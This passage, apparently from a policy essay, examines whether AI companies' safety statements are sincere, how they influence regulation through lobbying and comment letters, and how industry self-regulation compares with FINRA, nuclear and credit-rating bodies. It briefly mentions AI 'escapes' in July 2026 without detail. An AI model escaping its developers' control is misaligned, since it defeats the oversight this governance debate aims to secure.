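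The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to limit outside evaluators. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*), so it had not ended its work with METR. But the access was narrower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

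OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credited the company for its credible partners and for acting voluntarily. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

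Nine weeks is a short time to give outsiders broad access to a company full of trade secrets, so a cautious first phase might only reflect slow execution. The restrictions still make the access weaker evidence of OpenAI's commitment, because a company that approves the interviews can keep evaluators away from problems. The slow start will look like caution if OpenAI widens access over the coming year, but if the terms are the same a year from now, Altman's promise will look more like a response to bad publicity and to Anthropic.

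### What would count as strong evidence

The most persuasive evidence would be a documented conflict between safety and profit in which a company's tests put a model above one of its own thresholds, the safety staff recommended delay, and the executives followed or overruled them. Outsiders would need the test results, the recommendation and the date, both for that company and for a rival in the same position, because they can't tell from one company's record whether an insincere company would have behaved differently.

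Very little of this is public. The available evidence mostly leaves more than one explanation open, as the table shows.

| Case | Explanations still open | Record that would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks that became weaker | Changed belief, insincerity, or legal caution | A dated log of changes with reasons and test results |
| OpenAI's EU white paper | Changed belief, or a consistent wish to exempt current products | Its private requests to lawmakers in 2023 and later |
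| Anthropic's refusal | Sincerity about two uses, or a misjudged risk with some benefit to its reputation | Its internal estimate of the cost before February 26 |
| OpenAI's dismissals | A breach of rules, retaliation, or disagreement between safety staff and executives | The policies in force at the time and the investigation's findings |
| OpenAI's narrower access | Slow execution, or a promise it did not intend to keep in full | The evaluators' contracts and any refused requests |

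When a company's actions don't match its safety statements, the explanation outsiders most often overlook is disagreement inside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy staff were asking Congress for mandatory outside testing while its safety researchers were helping METR examine OpenAI's failures. Within weeks, other people at the company had fired three of those researchers. All of these groups could have been sincere. A lawmaker who hears a safety promise from a policy team needs to know who inside the company can overrule that team, and most companies don't say. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who holds the final decision or a veto under the companies' safety frameworks, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

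The evidence also comes from unrepresentative cases. The Pentagon dispute became public because both sides issued statements and then went to court. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals, and the researchers then published their letter. A company that quietly overruled its safety staff, or quietly delayed a dangerous model at great expense, would leave no public record. The Illinois audits may reveal some of these cases starting in 2028.

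## Influence on policy and the case for industry-led governance

Lawmakers may act on a company's argument whether or not the company believes it. Researchers have used interviews and news coverage to look for this influence on AI policy, and political scientists have long studied whether written comments change federal rules. Their findings matter for industry-led governance because letting companies write the rules is riskier if policymakers already give their arguments too much weight.

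### What experts told interviewers

In January and February 2024, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They showed the experts a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy (such as private meetings and dinners) in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and control of information about models in nine.

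Agenda-setting means shaping which problems and solutions policymakers consider, so it is close to framing. Interviewees described companies telling policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI if it wants to win an "AI arms race" with China. They thought companies could also set the agenda with safety language. A company that publishes its own safety policy gives lawmakers an idea of what reasonable regulation looks like before they have drafted any. One interviewee suspected that large companies might support rules that codified what they already did, because only their competitors would then have to change.

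The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* makes a similar argument about August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models while much of the industry was fighting SB 1047. AI Now concluded that the government had let industry lead. This fits OpenAI, which accepted voluntary tests and opposed the binding bill within about a week, but it fits Anthropic less well because Anthropic had cautiously favoured the amended bill.

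The interviews record what a particular group of observers noticed, whom Wei and colleagues found through lists, web searches and referrals. They contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They list only two interviewees as current or former congressional staff, so most were judging lawmakers' reasons from outside. The table of mechanisms may have prompted some answers. The interviews also took place before the fight over SB 1047 and the change of administration, so they can't show whether companies became more influential when their framing changed.

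Most of the experts interviewed did not think American AI policy already reflected regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues define as an outcome against the public interest that industry influence has caused. It is hard to show either that industry influence caused an outcome or that the outcome is against the public interest, and the experts named 14 different goals when asked what the public interest required.

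Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors, and one of those three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars. This counts somewhat against the suspicion that companies wanted licences to keep out newcomers, although 17 interviews from early 2024 can't rule it out.

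### What news articles can show

Birhane and colleagues built their list of 27 capture mechanisms from earlier research and from weekly meetings of seven experts over more than ten months. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. In 49 of the articles, companies or officials justified themselves with a recognisable narrative. The most common narrative was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15 and competitiveness in 12.

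The results depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They drew 25 at random from a collection that experts had shared in a private forum, and 75 from Reuters coverage of four events between 2023 and 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and officials moving between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%. The forum's members were looking for capture, so their collection probably exaggerates how common these practices are in the news. Reuters coverage may understate them, because private meetings rarely produce news stories.

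The list also counts behaviour that may influence nobody, such as a company hyping its technology or complaining in public about unfair rules. The total of 249 is therefore a better measure of reported attempts and lawbreaking than of successful influence. Birhane and colleagues make no causal claim, and one of the researchers says in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* that they can't show that attempts at capture disenfranchise citizens.

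The researchers found that governments repeated the industry's framing most often alongside the competitiveness narrative, in eight articles. Officials might have adopted this language from companies, but companies also adopt it from officials, as their 2025 letters to the White House showed.

Neither design can separate the effect of a framing from everything else that lawmakers and voters hear. A researcher could do that by describing the same bill to two randomly chosen groups and warning one about China and the other about catastrophe. Surveys give only a rough idea of public opinion. In a British survey that Birhane and colleagues cite, 72% of respondents said they needed stronger regulation to feel comfortable with AI, so the claim that regulation stifles innovation seems not to have persuaded most people there.

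### Whether comments change federal rules

Studies of federal rulemaking provide firmer evidence, because researchers can compare the proposed rule, the comments and the final rule. *Sweet-talking the fourth branch* (Yackee, 2006) looked for direct influence by interest groups on agencies, whereas earlier research had mostly treated that influence as working through Congress or the president. According to Tran and colleagues, work by Yackee and others shows that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

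*What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* lists evidence of similar influence at the Federal Reserve, the Environmental Protection Agency, and the departments of Transportation and Labor, and in the White House's review of draft rules. Haeder and Yackee studied that review using more than 1,500 regulations. They expected lobbying to work best when interest groups agreed with one another. Junk and Rasmussen found much the same for shared frames in Europe.

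Daniel Carpenter and his coauthors analysed more than 260,000 comments on the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen*. Wealthier organisations commented more often, and agencies were more likely to use text from their comments. Comments from companies worth more than $10 billion contained around 1,000 technical terms, compared with about 100 for smaller companies. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more of the comment's words appearing in the final rule.

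Carpenter's team thinks that money buys legal and technical sophistication, and that this sophistication changes rules. If the same is true of AI, trade associations may influence federal rules more than the companies' own letters do, since Tran and colleagues found that the associations cite far more law.

Kinnard (2026) found a comparable pattern in comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The SEC responded more to detailed, high-quality comments than to those from powerful members. This eases concerns about political pressure, but an agency that rewards detail still favours those who can afford to provide it.

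Other results suggest that influence is common but limited. *When Will They Listen?* reports that, for rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change policy succeeded significantly less often. A clarification can still matter a great deal if it determines which models a rule covers.

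Spangher and colleagues used a language model to compare 1,000 comments with the matching passages of the proposed and final rules. The final rule used wording from the comment in 13.8% of cases, and the agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4%. An annotator confirmed 80% of a sample of the apparent borrowings, so the true figure may be nearer 11%, plus any borrowing the model missed. Borrowing was more common in provisions the agency had added (26.0%) than in those it had modified (10.8%). Commenters may therefore have the most influence over provisions the agency has not yet written.

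An agency can also acknowledge a comment without acting on it. Tran and colleagues cite Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies wanting a record they can defend in court.

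Carpenter warns that even a rule that copies a company's wording may not be captured. The agency may already have been moving in that direction, other commenters may have asked for the same thing, or the company may have been right. To distinguish these cases from capture, a researcher would need to know what the agency intended before it heard from the company and judge whether the change served the public.

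All this research concerns binding federal rules, but agencies have issued few of those about AI. The binding laws on frontier models came from the states. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), an audit of 36 EPA rulemakings and 70,075 comments, divides each rule into separate legal obligations, matches comments to them, and checks which obligations the agency kept, revised or dropped. Researchers could adapt this method to state bills by matching each company's letter to the amendments that followed.

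California's legislature adopted many of the amendments to SB 1047 that Anthropic had requested. This is about as clear as public evidence of influence gets, though Senator Wiener may have been willing to make some of the changes anyway. Companies have also failed to get things they wanted from Congress, such as federal preemption in 2025.

### Companies know the most about their models

The case for industry-led governance starts from the premise that developers know their models better than outsiders do. This is largely true, since developers know how they trained a model and how it behaved in tests that outsiders never saw. Wei and colleagues accept that industry participation is desirable when it gives regulators this kind of expertise.

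AI companies can withhold what they know. Some interviewees said companies disclosed too little about their training data, and one noted that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Governments also know more than companies about some dangers, because much of the information needed to test for weapons risks is classified.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines a subtler use of expertise, in which companies present their evaluations as rigorous enough to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but also as part of a "nascent" science that lawmakers shouldn't regulate in detail yet. OpenAI used that word in its 2023 comment letter, and Amodei used it in 2024 when he argued against overly prescriptive legislation in California. Yew and Judge think the two claims reinforce each other, because more research makes voluntary testing look more credible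 while the need for more research remains a reason to postpone binding rules.

The claims are compatible, however. A test might be reliable enough for a company to act cautiously on its result and still be too crude to write into a statute that is hard to amend. The immaturity of the science is a good reason not to put particular tests into law, but a poor reason to oppose a legal duty to test with the best methods available. Amodei's position in 2024 was closer to this view than the quotation alone suggests, since Anthropic was willing to accept a legal duty to publish a safety plan and be truthful about it.

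Yew and Judge do not argue that the evaluations are ineffective. Their evidence is mostly company documents, which show how the argument works but not whether it changed a law. They come closest to showing an effect on law with open-source software, which Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave out of the AI Act. The final Act did exempt much of it, but Carpenter warns against treating this kind of agreement between a company's request and a law as proof of influence.

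Another weakness of testing, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), is that a model's scores on safety benchmarks don't indicate how it will behave after release, so they can't do for AI what crash tests do for cars. If this is right, it weakens both a government testing regime and the companies' claim to superior knowledge, because much of what the companies know is test results. The government and the companies would both need to monitor models after release and report what went wrong.

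### Rules go out of date

Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield made an early version of this argument in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They argued that public regulation moves much more slowly than AI and that governments have little money to spend on better methods. They proposed "regulatory markets", in which private regulators would sell their services to AI companies and governments would oversee the regulators.

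In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson agrees that rules about particular technologies age badly. Updating a rule requires so much procedure and carries so much legal risk that agencies often avoid it. But he wants courts to apply general law on matters such as fraud, contracts and harm, which predates these technologies and still works. The aging of rules therefore supports relying on courts as much as it supports letting industry lead. Courts mostly act after the harm, though, so they suit fraud much better than a catastrophe that could bankrupt the company responsible.

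How quickly a law becomes outdated also depends on what it specifies. A threshold of computing power may be obsolete in two years, but a duty to write, publish and follow a safety plan lasts longer because the developer can revise the plan as the technology changes. California, New York and Illinois chose this approach, which gives companies most of the flexibility they say they need but also lets them weaken their plans.

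The risk of political pressure on regulators is a stronger argument for private governance than speed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from every group whose work AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies. These groups might persuade it to restrict useful products to protect their own jobs. The paper also notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that shut out competitors.

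Congress could reduce the risk of pressure from other professions by limiting the regulator to catastrophic dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI. A lawyers' association would have little reason to lobby an agency that could not decide whether AI may give legal advice. But such a regulator would not cover privacy, fraud or discrimination, and Khan criticised OpenAI's federal plan for the same gap.

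The point about competitors fits the interviews, where few experts thought AI companies wanted to use regulation against rivals. But it does little to support industry-led governance. If companies mostly use their influence to weaken rules, letting them write the rules would make that problem worse.

### Reputation keeps companies honest

Customers, employees and investors can punish a company that behaves recklessly, which gives it a reason to be careful even without a law. Reputation seems to affect what companies do, as when OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

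However, reputation can influence only the conduct that outsiders can see, and Wang and colleagues found that most companies had published nothing about how they protected model weights. A company can also improve its reputation without changing its behaviour. Yew and Judge cite Anthropic's 2023 announcement of its safety policy, which assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude. That was reasonable if its existing models were below the danger thresholds, but it meant that customers could not yet learn from the policy whether Anthropic would make a real sacrifice.

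Companies made most of their 2026 promises about outside access after something had gone wrong, and they may forget those promises as the publicity fades. Reputation works reasonably well as a safeguard against defects that customers notice quickly and can recover from, but poorly against a rare disaster, because a company could take the risk for years and look as careful as its rivals.

### Industry-run bodies in other fields

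Other industries have regulated themselves with varying success. The clearest difference between them is whether a public authority stood behind the industry's own body.

| | Who pays | Can a company avoid it? | Public authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American brokers (FINRA) | Member firms | Generally not, if it deals with the public | The SEC approves the rules and can review penalties |
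| American nuclear plants (INPO) | The utilities | In theory, though all the operators belong | A federal regulator can shut a plant |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The seller of the bond | It could choose a different agency | Weak oversight |
| Frontier AI evaluators in 2026 | Varies | Yes, apart from duties under state law | No federal power to require their tests |

Demis Hassabis wants a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA's rules are binding because it can fine brokers or expel them from the business. Supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has also proved necessary. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police dealers on the Nasdaq stock market.

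Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff to inspect members' plants. The utilities had a strong shared interest in safety, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They also knew that the federal regulator could act if they did not. Frontier AI companies have a similar shared interest to some extent, because the escapes of July 2026 led to demands for rules on the whole industry, but they don't yet face a regulator with comparable powers.

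Yew and Judge compare AI evaluators to the credit-rating agencies. Banks paid the agencies to rate their bonds, so the agencies had an incentive to give good ratings. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for access or income faces similar pressure, even if nobody asks it to change a result. Wei and colleagues add that auditors and companies go to many of the same events, and that financial firms and their overseers often shared assumptions before the 2008 crisis.

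*Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later paper on Clark and Hadfield's idea, acknowledges that private regulators might help companies cheat on the government's goals, and that overseeing these regulators would need substantial public money. But a government might have to oversee only five or ten regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies.

This benefit disappears for frontier models, because only a handful of companies build them. Overseeing five private regulators would be no less work for a government than overseeing five developers. Having so few customers would also make the regulators more dependent on each one. A regulator funded equally by five developers would lose 20% of its income if one left, compared with about 0.03% for a body funded equally by 3,000 brokers. FINRA's model is therefore harder to apply to frontier developers than to the many companies that build products on their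 models.

### Disclosure, testing and legal force

Shifting framings make it harder for lawmakers to know what a company wants, and better disclosure could help. Federal lobbying reports could state whether a company supported, opposed or sought to amend each bill, as Illinois witness slips already do. Lawmakers could also require companies to file the amendments they propose in private. This would expose a company that tried to weaken a bill it had publicly supported.

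Disclosure would need to start early. One of Wei's interviewees thought industry had the most influence before anyone had drafted a proposal, and the higher rate of borrowing in newly added provisions is consistent with that. Most of the experts doubted that transparency alone would be enough. A company could comply fully with disclosure rules and still get its way because nobody else had the staff to answer its arguments, so Wei and colleagues also recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for researchers.

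Independent testing matters more when companies' statements are unreliable, but it is less useful if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator. Congress could fund the tests through a compulsory fee on all large developers and let a public body assign the evaluators. Government involvement would not guarantee openness, though. Yew and Judge point out that Britain's AI Safety Institute often kept its results confidential, citing security and intellectual property. A sensible compromise would be to publish whether a model passed and what the developer did about any failure, but keep dangerous technical details secret.

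A legally binding safety promise would not depend on the company's current framing. Binding rules could also help sincere companies. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that creates a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a particular use. When both face suitable safety standards, each can rely on the other to do its share, and the product becomes safer and better than it would be without regulation. Weak rules that apply only to the second company can make the product less safe, perhaps because the first company leaves more of the safety work to the second.

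That result is theoretical and assumes strict penalties for breaking the standard. Still, it is a reason for caution about the common industry proposal, which IBM made to the Senate in 2023, to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. It also supports Anthropic's argument for SB 53 that companies can compete without cutting their safety programmes if the law binds all of them.

A law that only enforces companies' own plans would leave them free to write vaguer ones. The law therefore needs to set minimum requirements for what a plan must cover and let someone outside the company reject a plan that falls short. It can leave the choice of tests to a standards body that includes industry experts, so that the methods keep up with the technology. Companies would then contribute their expertise without deciding whether the requirements apply to them.

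Lawmakers can also act on a company's safety framing before it changes. If a chief executive calls for mandatory testing, a committee can write that proposal into a bill, with a start date and penalties, and ask the company for its position in writing. No senator had such a bill ready when Altman suggested a licensing agency in 2023, so two years later he could reject prior approval without withdrawing support for any particular text.
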